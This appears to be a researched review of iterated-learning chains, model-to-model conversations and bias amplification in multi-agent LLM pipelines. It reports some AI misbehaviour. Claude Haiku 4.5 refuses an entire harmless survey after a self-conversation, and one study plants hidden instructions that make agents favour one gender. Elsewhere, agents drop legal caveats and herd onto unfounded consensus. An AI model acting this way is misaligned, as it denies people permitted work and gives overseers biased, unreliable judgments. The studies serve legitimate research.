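If these endpoints are priors, they should also help predict the model's other answers. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with questions about whether a protein switches a gene on or off. For proteins that switch genes on, the prior from the chains predicted GPT-4's judgments barely better than a flat prior that treats all strengths alike (correlations of 0.86 and 0.85). For proteins that switch genes off, the prior from the chains had a higher correlation than the flat prior (0.79 against 0.72) but a slightly larger typical error. These results are only weak evidence that the chains found the model's real prior.

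In the coin task, GPT-4 read the outcome of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The program then used that prediction to generate the next ten flips. Over the chain, the predictions moved toward 0% or 100% heads, as if the model had a prior favoring completely biased coins. Chains of human participants have shown a similar pattern.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a simpler explanation, in which the model just repeats the proportion it sees. Seven heads in ten lead to a prediction of 70 in 100. The next ten flips might contain six heads or eight, and the next prediction changes to match. Eventually a set of ten is all heads or all tails, and every set after it is the same. A chain that starts with seven heads ends at all heads 70% of the time and at all tails 30% of the time.

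Random changes accumulate until the chain reaches an extreme value it can't leave, even though nothing in the process favors extreme coins. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior" and propose testing for it by starting chains from different values. The chains should all end in the same way if they reveal a prior, but their ends should depend on the start if the model only repeats proportions.

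They ran the coin task on six models at temperature 1:

| Model | Where the chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All heads or all tails | Yes, as simple repetition predicts |
| GPT-4o | All heads | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | All tails | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Around half heads | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly few heads | No |

GPT-4o provides the clearest case of a small quirk deciding where a chain ends. The model avoided predicting zero heads, even after ten tails. A chain could therefore leave all tails but not all heads, so nearly every chain ended at all heads. Cui and Yu suggest that GPT-4o may simply repeat proportions except in such extreme cases, and they don't think its prior favors coins that always land heads. The result also shows a limit of their test, because chains can become independent of their starting points without revealing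 a prior.

In the lifespan task, by contrast, all the models reached similar distributions from every start. So the theory may describe a model well on one task and badly on another. Temperature isn't enough to tell whether the theory will fit either, since GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same answer every time at a setting that should allow variety.

### Artificial languages and retrained models

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) tested whether language models make invented languages more regular. The languages used words such as "watopo" to describe 27 pictures that differed in shape, color and number. The prompts gave two copies of Llama 3 70B a vocabulary for 15 of the pictures. The copies used it to communicate with each other and then named all 27. Some of these names became the vocabulary for the next generation. The researchers ran six chains of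 eight generations each.

The languages became much easier for the models to reproduce, and most of the improvement came after one generation. They also became more ambiguous. The share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%, so the same word often stood for several pictures. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that transmission can amplify weak learning biases in language models.

The experiment doesn't show that the biases were weak, however, because the researchers didn't measure them separately. A change that is mostly complete after one generation suggests a fairly strong bias. In each generation, the researchers also passed on only the vocabulary of the agent whose words best matched the structure of the pictures, which favored structured languages whatever the model's own leaning. Structure still didn't increase reliably across generations, so the growing ambiguity is better evidence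 of the model's own tendencies.

Other studies change the model itself. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reviews an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which 300 generations of small neural networks learned quantifiers, which are words like "most" or "some". Earlier work had shown that such networks more easily learn quantifiers for which adding more cases never turns a true statement false, such as "at least three" but not "an even number of". So here, at least, researchers had established the individual bias before they ran the chains. The chains started from random meanings and came to produce quantifiers of the easier kinds.

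In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used the full-sized language models LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The models wrote 50,000 passages per generation, which became the training data for the next generation. The researchers always retrained the original model instead of the latest one, so only the text carried over, as in a transmission chain.

The share of regular English verb forms in LLaMA-2's output rose from 62% to 64% after one generation and to 87% after ten. The rare past tense "wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the common "went" mostly survived. This is good evidence of accumulation, since the share rose slightly in every generation. It's less clear that the chain exaggerated the original model's preference for regular forms, because showing that would require a separate measure of how strong the preference was.

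Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the first training texts were artificially regular, the score started at 0.52 and ended at 0.33. The gap between the two kinds of chain shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, as one would expect if the influence of the first training texts faded in both.

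Selecting informative passages prevented the fall. When a larger model rated the passages on how well they conveyed information, and the researchers kept the best 70%, the score was still 0.48 after ten generations. Keeping a random 70% didn't help. The endpoint therefore depended on which passages the researchers kept as well as on the learner's biases.

### Do language models have priors?

Ren and colleagues (2024) make the strongest theoretical claim about language models. Guo and colleagues summarize it as a proof that if a model's use of its prompt approximates Bayesian inference, repetition steadily amplifies the biases in its prior. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) also cites this work as showing that iterated learning gradually amplifies subtle biases.

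When each agent in a chain samples from its posterior, the prior's influence accumulates until the starting text no longer matters, but the preference itself doesn't get stronger. A 60/40 preference leads to a 60/40 split in where long chains end. For nearly all chains to end the same way, the agents have to pick the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, learn from several others, or depart from the theory in some other way.

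Guo and colleagues note that steady amplification doesn't predict a score that rises and then falls. The two can still be compatible, because a chain's overall distribution can get closer to its destination at every step while one property of the texts rises and then falls.

Perez and colleagues don't use the theory. They consider it potentially problematic to assume that language models have priors in the way people do. They also measure a property of the text, such as its toxicity, whereas iterated learning is about what a learner concludes about the world. In a rephrasing chain, it isn't obvious what the hypothesis would be, because the agent already has the whole text and doesn't need to infer a rule behind it.

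Griffiths and Kalish define a prior as everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder for a learner to adopt. A prior in this sense need not be a belief, and it could include a language model's training. But it predicts where a chain will end only if the agents combine it with the evidence by Bayes' rule and then sample from the result. GPT-4o-mini didn't do this with coins, although its lifespan predictions were compatible with it. The theory is therefore most useful for explaining how a weak leaning could decide where a chain ends, and measuring the steps directly is a safer way to predict a particular chain.

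### In what sense the endpoint is new

The one-step rule determines everything a long chain can do, so any leaning the chain acquires must have a basis in that rule. Someone who knew how the model responds to every possible text could calculate the result without running any chains.

In practice, nobody knows the whole rule. Developers test models mostly on ordinary inputs, and a long chain can reach inputs that those tests leave out. A test of GPT-4o on coins with three to seven heads would probably have shown that it repeats proportions accurately. But the model's response to zero heads, which that test would not have covered, determined where the chains ended. The endpoint would have been new to the tester, even though the model would have responded to zero heads the same way from the start.

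The same reasoning shows when a chain can overshoot. If every agent moves the text partway toward what it would have written on its own, the average chain approaches that point and never passes it. But agents may instead adjust the text relative to what they receive. For example, an agent told to make a message "a little shorter" might write 100 words from scratch, but still shorten a 50-word message. A chain of such agents can end far beyond anything one of them would write alone. GPT-4o's chains probably overshot in this sense, since the model is unlikely to predict 100 heads for a coin it knows nothing about, but Cui and Yu didn't test this.

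Experiments have to establish how often such surprises occur in chains of ordinary text. Perez and colleagues could predict the endpoints of their chains fairly well from the first ten steps, which suggests that the rule didn't change much later. A more direct test would be to take texts from late in a chain, mix them with human-written texts that have the same scores, and give each text to a single agent. If the agent shifts both kinds by the same amount, one-step tests on ordinary texts are enough to predict where the chain ends.

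## Conversations between models, and chains that mix them

Unlike the agents in a transmission chain, two models in conversation normally see the whole exchange, so the opening message can influence every later one. Conversations with different openings can converge only in their latest messages, because their full transcripts always differ, whereas two chains can become indistinguishable. The argument that every greedy chain ends in a loop also fails for conversations, because the transcript gets longer with each message and the model never receives the same input twice. Two models may still end up repeating one phrase, but they are not guaranteed to.

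A reply also doesn't have to preserve the message it answers. In this respect, conversations are closest to chains with the "continue" instruction, which had the strongest attractors in the telephone-game study.

### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

Anthropic described the best-known case in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the testing report it released with the model in May 2025. The researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom".

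In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity. Many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages with little more than "[Perfect stillness]". Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had emerged without intentional training for it.

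The 90–100% figure describes the turn to philosophy, but Ko and Geiping apply it to the whole progression, including the final symbolic stage. The closest figures for the later stages come from a word count of 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them and the folded-hands emoji in 42.5%. The spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but this average is misleading because 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses were in a single conversation.

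The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a specific task or role. In one test, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behavior, and the model began with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing but ended with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open."

When the copies could end an open conversation themselves, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not yet reached the spiritual stage.

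### Mutual reinforcement, or a goodbye that cannot end

Scott Alexander proposed the most popular explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). On his account, training Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious gave it a slight "hippie" bias. The bias is too small to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it accumulates when two copies of Claude respond to each other's slightly biased replies.

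In *Claude Finds God* (2025), an interview with the Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, Bowman thought this explanation was about right. He said that models learn during fine-tuning to take conversations in a warm and curious direction, and that building on that 50 times produces mantras and spiral emoji. But Fish was surprised that this one tendency dominated so consistently, since Claude presumably has many others that could grow in the same way.

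One of the interviewers, Clara Collier, raised a better objection. If each copy exaggerates what the other just said, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it calms down and ends in near silence. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation doesn't predict this. If each reply reinforced the focus on consciousness, the philosophy should get deeper and deeper, but these conversations move away from philosophy.

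The leaning also probably wasn't weak to begin with. An open prompt leaves much more room for it than a question about flatworms does. In the system card's main example, the first message already suggests comparing the two models' experiences. Amplification isn't needed to explain why nearly every conversation reached philosophy.

The later stages may have a more mundane cause, which is that the models have to keep replying after the conversation is over. Bowman described them as reaching a natural stopping point and expressing gratitude before moving into bliss. When they could leave, they left at about that point. Developers rarely test how a model responds to dozens of farewells, so this would resemble the coin chains in which GPT-4o's response to zero heads decided the outcome. It doesn't explain why the farewells become mystical instead of merely repetitive, but Claude's warmth may well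 be the reason. One test would be to give a single copy a finished, friendly conversation between two people and ask it to keep replying.

### What other models do

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) repeated the experiment with seven other models, most of them newer. Each model held five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself. The conversations began with "Hello!" and ran under a prompt that promised complete freedom. A judge model then assigned each conversation to one of six phases, and the researchers counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss.

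Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached bliss within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. These models come from four developers, so the effect is not specific to Anthropic's training. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The study included no conversations by its two strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so it doesn't show where theirs would end.

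A conversation that avoids bliss can still get stuck. In one example, two copies of Grok 4.3 invented a lawsuit over a flood and followed it through repeated hearings and appeals, with message after message beginning "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch". The judge rating the conversation put it in phase 1, "initialization", because the six phases describe progress toward bliss and have no category for an endless legal story.

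The opening message can also determine where a conversation ends up. All five of DeepSeek's conversations that opened with "Hello!" reached bliss. Three others used the same prompt but opened with an arithmetic problem, and none of those reached it. Three conversations is a small sample, but the result is consistent with an early turn having a lasting effect. It also means that bliss, at least for DeepSeek, attracts conversations from only some starting points.

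A conversation can also affect what a model does afterward. With its own conversation still in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined all 42 questions of a survey that it otherwise answered in full. Most of the other models responded safely to harmful requests more often after a conversation than before. The improvement was larger after conversations that reached bliss, but these came mostly from different models than the conversations that didn't. An arithmetic conversation also made DeepSeek safer, so the spiritual content may have contributed little to the improvement.

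### Debates between copies and between different models

Ko and Geiping had two models debate one of 20 topics, such as zoos or the death penalty, for 20 turns. One model received a viewpoint in favor and the other a viewpoint against. Some debates were between copies of one model, and others were between two different models, in 17 pairings.

The researchers converted each message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that what remained mostly reflected how a model writes and argues. They call the last message of a debate its endpoint.

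Debates between copies of the same model started out similar and then diverged by model. This happened even when the copies weren't assigned sides, and repeated runs ended in similar places. In a judge model's ratings, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others, with lines such as "The conversation was real and constrained." Grok 4.1 agreed least and rebutted most, while Nvidia's Nemotron agreed often and emphatically.

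The statistical evidence for separate end regions is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest rival, then divide it by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat any score above 1 as separation, and all eight models score between 1.50 and 4.08. But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two clouds of points equals the squared distance between their centers plus the spread of each cloud. Even two identical clouds would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. The score doesn't show that these four are distinct from their nearest rival, Gemini Flash, though they may be, since Gemini Flash's unusually compact cloud lowers their scores.

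Messages on different topics did not generally converge either. For five of the eight models, they were further apart at the end than at the beginning. Each model seems to develop a recognizable manner during a debate, but this is a much looser attractor than the one for certainty in the sweetener chains.

### Who moves whom

For mixed pairs, the researchers first asked whether the two models ended closer together than usual:

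contraction = 1 − (distance between endpoints when the models debate each other) / (distance between their endpoints when each debates a copy)

The contraction averaged 23.6% and ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash, which ended very slightly further apart. Part of the contraction probably doesn't require a change of style, because two speakers in the same debate are discussing the same last point, whereas the endpoints used for comparison come from two separate debates.

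The second measure shows how far each model moved. Let a be model A's endpoint when it debates a copy, b the same for model B, and m model A's endpoint when it debates B. Model A's shift toward its partner is

α = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

This is the position of m along the line from a to b. It is 0 if A ends level with its own usual endpoint and 1 if it ends level with B's. (Ko and Geiping call it "partnerward pull", but it covers a whole debate, not one step.)

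| Model | Average shift toward partner |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 |

The values near 0.5 are poor evidence that a partner had any influence. A message at 0.5 is equally far from both usual endpoints. It could be a compromise between them, but a message that resembled neither would score about the same, because unrelated points in a space with so many dimensions tend to be equally far apart. Such a message would also lie to the side of the line between the usual endpoints, by about 0.87 of the line's length, and the measured endpoints lay about 0.82 to the side.

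The two ends of the table are more informative. Claude Haiku clearly stayed closer to its own usual endpoint than to its partners'. GPT-4.1 nano ended closer to its partner's usual endpoint, but it was paired only with GPT-4o mini, which is too little evidence to show that it is the most easily influenced model in general.

Ko and Geiping call a model dominant in a pair if its partner shifts more than it does. Claude Haiku was dominant in all five of its pairings, although the result with Qwen 3.5 was well within the margin of error. In other pairs, which model is dominant depends on the method. When the researchers averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before comparing them, contraction rose to 44.0% and the dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 pairs.

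Their ratings of style are easier to interpret. Models commented on the conversation more when debating Claude Haiku than when debating a copy of themselves, and they flattered more when debating GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini Flash Lite. Style can evidently spread from one model to another within a conversation.

### Friendlier debates without more extreme opinions

Ko and Geiping tested whether repeated exchange always amplifies a leaning. If it does, a model that slightly favors a proposal should favor it more and more strongly as it talks to a copy of itself. They had each agent rate its agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 5 after every turn.

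Opinions didn't become steadily more extreme. When models weren't assigned sides, each settled at its own level of support for the proposals. Grok 4.1 was relatively supportive, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint. When different models debated from opposite sides, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral, whichever side they started on. Some GPT agents that had started as opponents became supporters, while Grok remained strongly supportive.

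The agents came to sound much more certain and much friendlier, without taking more extreme positions on the topic. Between the first three turns and the last three, average agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, positivity rose from 0.16 to 0.48, and hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10.

This is good evidence against a general rule that conversation amplifies whatever leaning is present. It is weaker evidence about any particular opinion, because these are self-reports on 20 topics, and a few opinions could have drifted without it showing in the averages. Someone who read only the last messages could also mistake their warmth and confidence for a consensus that the agents' own ratings don't show.

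### Do different leanings cancel in a chain?

Mixing models seems an obvious way to prevent drift in a true transmission chain, since one model's leaning might undo another's. The simple equation for accumulation shows when this works. Suppose each step goes at random to model A or model B, with attractor positions m_A and m_B and pulls k_A and k_B. The chain settles, on average, where the expected shifts balance:

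k_A(m_A − x) + k_B(m_B − x) = 0

which gives

x = (k_A m_A + k_B m_B) / (k_A + k_B)

A chain that mixes two models has its own attractor, which is the average of the two models' attractors weighted by their pull. If one model draws certainty toward 0.2 and the other toward 0.8 with equal pull, the chain settles at 0.5. If the first has a pull of 0.3 and the second only 0.1, the chain settles at 0.35, closer to the attractor of the model that rewrites more heavily. With strict alternation, the value would switch between 0.31 after the first model and 0.36 after the second, so the final text would depend slightly on which model wrote last.

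If both models lean the same way, mixing them changes very little. With attractors at 0.7 and 0.8 that pull equally, a mixed chain drifts toward 0.75, so a text that starts at 0.3 becomes far more certain whether the chain uses either model or both.

Pulls that cancel perfectly can keep a chain away from the extremes, but they don't preserve the starting value. In the example with equal pulls toward 0.2 and 0.8, a text that starts at 0.9 also ends at 0.5. The chain would preserve the starting value only if the models added opposite fixed amounts, such as 0.01 up and 0.01 down, regardless of the text they received.

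Real models lean in opposite directions more often on some properties than on others. In the telephone-game study, the attractors for toxicity were in almost the same place for every model, so there were no opposite leanings to cancel out. The attractors for positivity differed more, and adding the smaller Llama3 model to a chain should make the chain's texts less positive.

Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee variety either, as the four that all drifted into bliss show. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave eight models from six developers a survey about reality, knowledge and human nature. The models agreed every time on 53 of its 119 possible answers, either all choosing the answer or all rejecting it. They may have rejected some answers simply because they are implausible, but the models evidently share many assumptions.

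The few experiments with mixed chains are consistent with this. When Mohamed and colleagues mixed two models in translation chains through Thai, factual accuracy was between the results for each model alone, as averaging would predict. Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o mini with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash for 50 rephrasings of sentences from book summaries. The outputs varied, but some sentences still recurred. The two-step paraphrasing cycle that Wang and colleagues found also persisted when they alternated between four models.

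There is no theoretical reason to expect anything else, because two models that take turns can be treated as one larger agent with a fixed one-step rule. But counting repeated sentences doesn't show where tone or certainty settles. To find out, one could run each model alone on the same varied texts, estimate the position and pull of its attractor, and check whether the mixed chain ends at the average of the two positions, weighted by pull. If it doesn't, the models must be responding to each other's wording in a way that neither shows alone, and testing them separately would not be enough.

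## Agents that pass on judgments

Agents in an organization often pass on decisions as well as texts. One agent might rank job applicants and explain the ranking, a second might review it, and a third might make the final recommendation. If each agent takes its predecessor's opinion as a reason to be more confident, a slight preference at the start could become a firm one by the end, even though every agent can read the applications.

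Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, report this effect and conclude that chains amplify bias even when the individual agents are neutral. Preferences did get stronger in most of their experiments, but their claim that the agents were neutral is much more doubtful.

### Four agents, three candidates

Li and colleagues started with 70 scenarios from a discrimination test by Anthropic. The original test describes one person and asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient should get a kidney transplant. Most models say yes whoever the patient is, so the researchers put three people of different age, gender and race into each scenario. The agent had to divide a probability of 1 among them and give a reason.

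In the simplest design, four copies of a model answered a question in turn, and each received the question along with the reasons given by all the earlier copies. This isn't a strict transmission chain, because no copy depends on its predecessor for the facts.

The researchers scored each answer with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With three options, it equals two-thirds of the difference between the highest and the lowest probability. An even split scores 0, an answer of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.267, and an answer of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.400. The relative Gini is an agent's average score over the 70 scenarios divided by the first agent's average. If the first agent averages 0.267 and the fourth 0.400, the fourth has a relative Gini of 1.5. (The paper also gives a second formula, whose values are 1.5 times as large, but the factor cancels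 in the ratio.)

The averages are easier to picture as the gap between the most and the least favored candidate:

| Model | Gap, first agent (points) | Gap, fourth agent (points) | Relative Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 58 | 1.42 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 23 | 29 | 1.29 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 22 | 18 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-Max | 21 | 32 | 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 28 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 24 | 1.65 |
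| GPT-4o | 12 | 16 | 1.41 |
| Step-1-flash | 10 | 13 | 1.22 |

Seven of the eight models became more decisive along the chain. Gemini-1.5-pro became less decisive, although the paper describes the increase as consistent. In five of those seven models, about half or more of the increase occurred at the second agent.

Larger groups had larger increases for most of the models tested, but not for DeepSeek-R1. In the "fully connected" design, a judge, a doctor, an engineer, a lawyer, a merchant and a summarizer formed a densely linked group, and four such groups worked one after another. The relative Gini compares each group's summarizer with the very first judge:

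| Models in the groups | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.69 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Both | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.44 |

GPT-4o-mini's preferences doubled in strength, with almost all of the increase in the first two rounds, but they started out weak. In a single group of this kind, the first judge's gap was 13 points for GPT-4o-mini and 39 for DeepSeek-R1. Doubling GPT-4o-mini's gap gives 26 points, and multiplying DeepSeek-R1's by 1.2 gives 47. DeepSeek-R1 therefore probably still had much stronger preferences at the end, despite less amplification.

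The mixture's result lies between the other two, as expected if the models' leanings average out. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, cites this result as a reason not to treat mixing providers as an established remedy. That is fair, but this is only one mixture, and its ratio depends on which of the two models was the first judge.

### Roles and the reviewer's dip

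Li and colleagues also tested whether different roles would keep a chain balanced. When the four agents in series had the roles of a doctor, an engineer, a lawyer and a merchant, preferences again grew stronger for every model except Gemini-1.5-pro. When the roles were a judge, an analyst, a reviewer and a summarizer, preferences grew stronger for all eight models.

The reviewer, which had to evaluate the earlier analyses, weakened the preference in six of the eight models, though only barely in Qwen-Max. For DeepSeek-V3, the gap fell from 22 points to 14, below the judge's 17. The summarizer then raised it back to 22.

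The paper presents this as a temporary pause in the amplification. But each role may have its own level of decisiveness, and the chain would then end high because the last agent is a summarizer. In the fully connected group of DeepSeek-R1 agents, the doctor and the engineer had gaps of more than 50 points, while the lawyer's was 26. An agent can evidently weaken a strong opinion considerably if its role gives it a reason to. Putting the reviewer last would show whether the order matters.

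### Were the single agents neutral?

The agents had instructions to consider demographics. In the chains of identical agents, the prompt was to make a decision "considering factors such as age, race, gender, etc." The prompts for judges were more explicit. An agent that preferred someone for their age was therefore partly following its instructions.

The first agents weren't neutral by the paper's own measure either, since their gaps averaged between 10 and 40 points. Rounding may explain some of this. In one printed example, a Gemini agent found no valid reason to prefer any of three visa applicants, but answered 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which it described as dividing the probability as evenly as possible. That answer scores 0.067, close to the first agents' averages of 0.070 for Step-1-flash and 0.077 for GPT-4o. Much of these two models' supposed initial bias could therefore come from rounding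 answers to one decimal place.

The Gini coefficient measures how decisive an agent is, not how prejudiced it is. An agent that strongly preferred the oldest candidate in half of the scenarios and the youngest in the other half would get a high score without favoring either age group overall.

In one printed example, Qwen-Max agents gave a 50-year-old a probability of 0.8 to 0.9 of getting a kidney ahead of patients aged 80 and 90 because he would probably benefit for longer, and many doctors might agree. In a hiring scenario, GPT-4o agents came to favor a candidate who had helped launch a diversity initiative, which the descriptions of the other two candidates didn't mention. In a scenario about suspending writers from a website, DeepSeek-R1 agents increasingly "prioritized" a 100-year-old woman, from 0.5 to 0.7, but it isn't clear whether this meant protecting her account or suspending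 it.

Li and colleagues examined which groups the agents preferred in one chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, where the last agent tended to choose younger people, women and Black people. They don't report the first agent's choices, so the chain may only have passed on a preference that was there from the start.

Even so, the study is better evidence of amplification than most rewriting chains provide, because it measures a single agent's preference and the chain's preference on the same scale. Several models became more decisive after reading earlier opinions. When each agent saw only the previous agent's reasons, the two DeepSeek models still became more decisive, but less so than when they saw the full history.

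To predict what a group will do, one therefore has to test how an agent responds to the opinions of others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. One agent's responses in such situations were enough to predict whether posts would spread through whole networks.

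### One sentence about young people

In the visa scenario, the applicants were salespeople aged 40, 60 and 90 with identical qualifications. The researchers added one sentence to the prompt, "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society," and ran the chain again. The first agent now gave the 40-year-old 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the other three agents gave him 0.7.

When agents are asked to consider age, the sentence is an argument for the youngest applicant, though Li and colleagues call it neutral and describe the result as a serious vulnerability. The first agent wrote that it was following the prompt. The sentence widened the gap from 10 points to 50 before a second agent was involved, and the rest of the chain added only another 10.

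The reasons changed in a more worrying way. The first agent ended with a warning that real visa decisions must not discriminate by age, race or gender. The second reduced this to a clause, and the third and fourth left it out. Someone who read only the last answer would see a confident choice based on age, with no hint that it would be illegal. This is a single example, but the hedges in the library story disappeared in the same way.

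### When following others is rational

Li and colleagues attribute amplification to agents that uncritically agree with their predecessors. But economists have long known that even perfectly rational people may follow others and end up wrong.

Suppose that either A or B is correct, with equal probability. Each agent gets a private clue that is right two times out of three and sees what the earlier agents chose, but not their clues. The first agent gets a clue for A and chooses A, and so does the second. If the third gets a clue for B, it knows of two clues for A and only one for B, so it should choose A. The fourth and all later agents are in the same position.

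An informational cascade, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) called it in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, begins when an agent does best to follow its predecessors regardless of its own information. From then on, agents' choices reveal nothing about their private information. As *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) notes, rational agents therefore ignore choices that others made after the cascade began.

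If agents with evenly balanced evidence follow their own clue, 20% of the cascades in this example end at the wrong option, however many agents there are. A vote among 100 agents who each followed their own clue would almost never be wrong. A little new evidence can also overturn a cascade, because a consensus of a thousand agents may rest on only two clues.

Confidence should rise along a chain when each agent adds independent evidence. If the agents in the example passed on their clues and all of these pointed to A, the probability of A would be 67% after one clue, 80% after two and 89% after three. But in a cascade, the probability should stay at 80% however many agents join, apart from the effect of an agent's own clue.

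The agents in the candidate experiment had no private clues, since they all read the same descriptions. Within each chain, they were also copies of the same model. A later copy might notice an argument the first one missed, which would justify some added confidence. But in the printed examples, the later agents mostly restate earlier reasons, sometimes word for word, so most of their added confidence seems unjustified.

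Language models can do better when the evidence is independent. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers, and told them how accurate each source was. The models' confidence generally rose with the evidence, as it should. When clues and advisers were right only 55% of the time, the models gave advisers a weight of about 1.55 and their own clue a weight of 0.81, where 1 is correct. The extra weight on advisers is a small error, equivalent to treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as if they were right about 58% of the time. With more reliable evidence, the models gave too little weight to both sources. The advisers had formed their opinions independently, so the study doesn't show whether models would discount advisers who had copied each other.

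### Cascades that end in different places

Small errors of this kind matter more when hundreds of agents influence each other. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 13 models recommended songs based on titles and lyrics. For each model, 16 separate populations of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each of the 48 songs already had, and one population of 1,440 agents did not see these counts.

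In the populations that saw the counts, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did, for 12 models when the songs were in random order and for all 13 when the most popular came first. Populations of the same model therefore ended up with different favorites, which shows that a group of agents can become very one-sided without a shared leaning toward the side it ends on. This is almost the opposite of an attractor in a transmission chain, because these populations started out the same and moved apart.

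In the human experiment that inspired this one, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 populations. With language models, it did not do so consistently. The comparison is rough, since people listened to real songs and downloaded them. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues the opposite about capability. In its chains of agents judging applications, small models agreed with each other about 90% of the time, and large ones more than 99.9%. But agreement alone doesn't show that the agents are copying, because identical large models may reach the same conclusion, or make the same mistake, without seeing each other's answers. The paper's clearest evidence of influence is that denials rose by 23% when an agent described a risk as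 "slightly elevated but acceptable" instead of using neutral terms for the same data. So a hedge can also become more important along a chain, when the next agent reads it as a warning.

### Planted bias in a pipeline with a judge

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced the bias themselves, so there was no doubt about where it came from. Their agents predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, and some of the agents had a hidden instruction to favor either female or male students in borderline cases.

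The simplest system had only a predictor. The second added an explainer, which summarized patterns in the data for the predictor. The third also had a judge and a conventional statistical model, which the hidden instructions couldn't affect. If the predictor and the statistical model agreed, the system used the statistical model's answer. Otherwise, the judge decided.

The researchers measured bias by how far the instruction shifted predictions. If it lowers the favored group's predicted failure rate from 30% to 20% and raises the other group's from 30% to 35%, the score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. These are the results for mathematics students when the instruction favored women:

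| Model | Biased predictor alone | Biased explainer and predictor | Full system, only predictor biased | Full system, all agents biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.132 | 0.030 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.053 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.497 | 0.077 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.161 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.296 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.143 |

The table mostly shows suppression of bias, although Wu and colleagues emphasize amplification. With four of the five models, the full system was less biased than a lone predictor even when all its language model agents were biased, though for Gemini 3 the difference was small. When only the predictor was biased, the statistical model and the judge reduced the bias by an average of 74% compared with the explainer-predictor system.

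The paper also says that the combined bias can exceed the sum of the biases from exposing each agent separately. In these data, this is true of only two of the five models, and the excess is clear only for Gemini 3, where the separate biases add up to 0.188 and the combined bias is 0.366.

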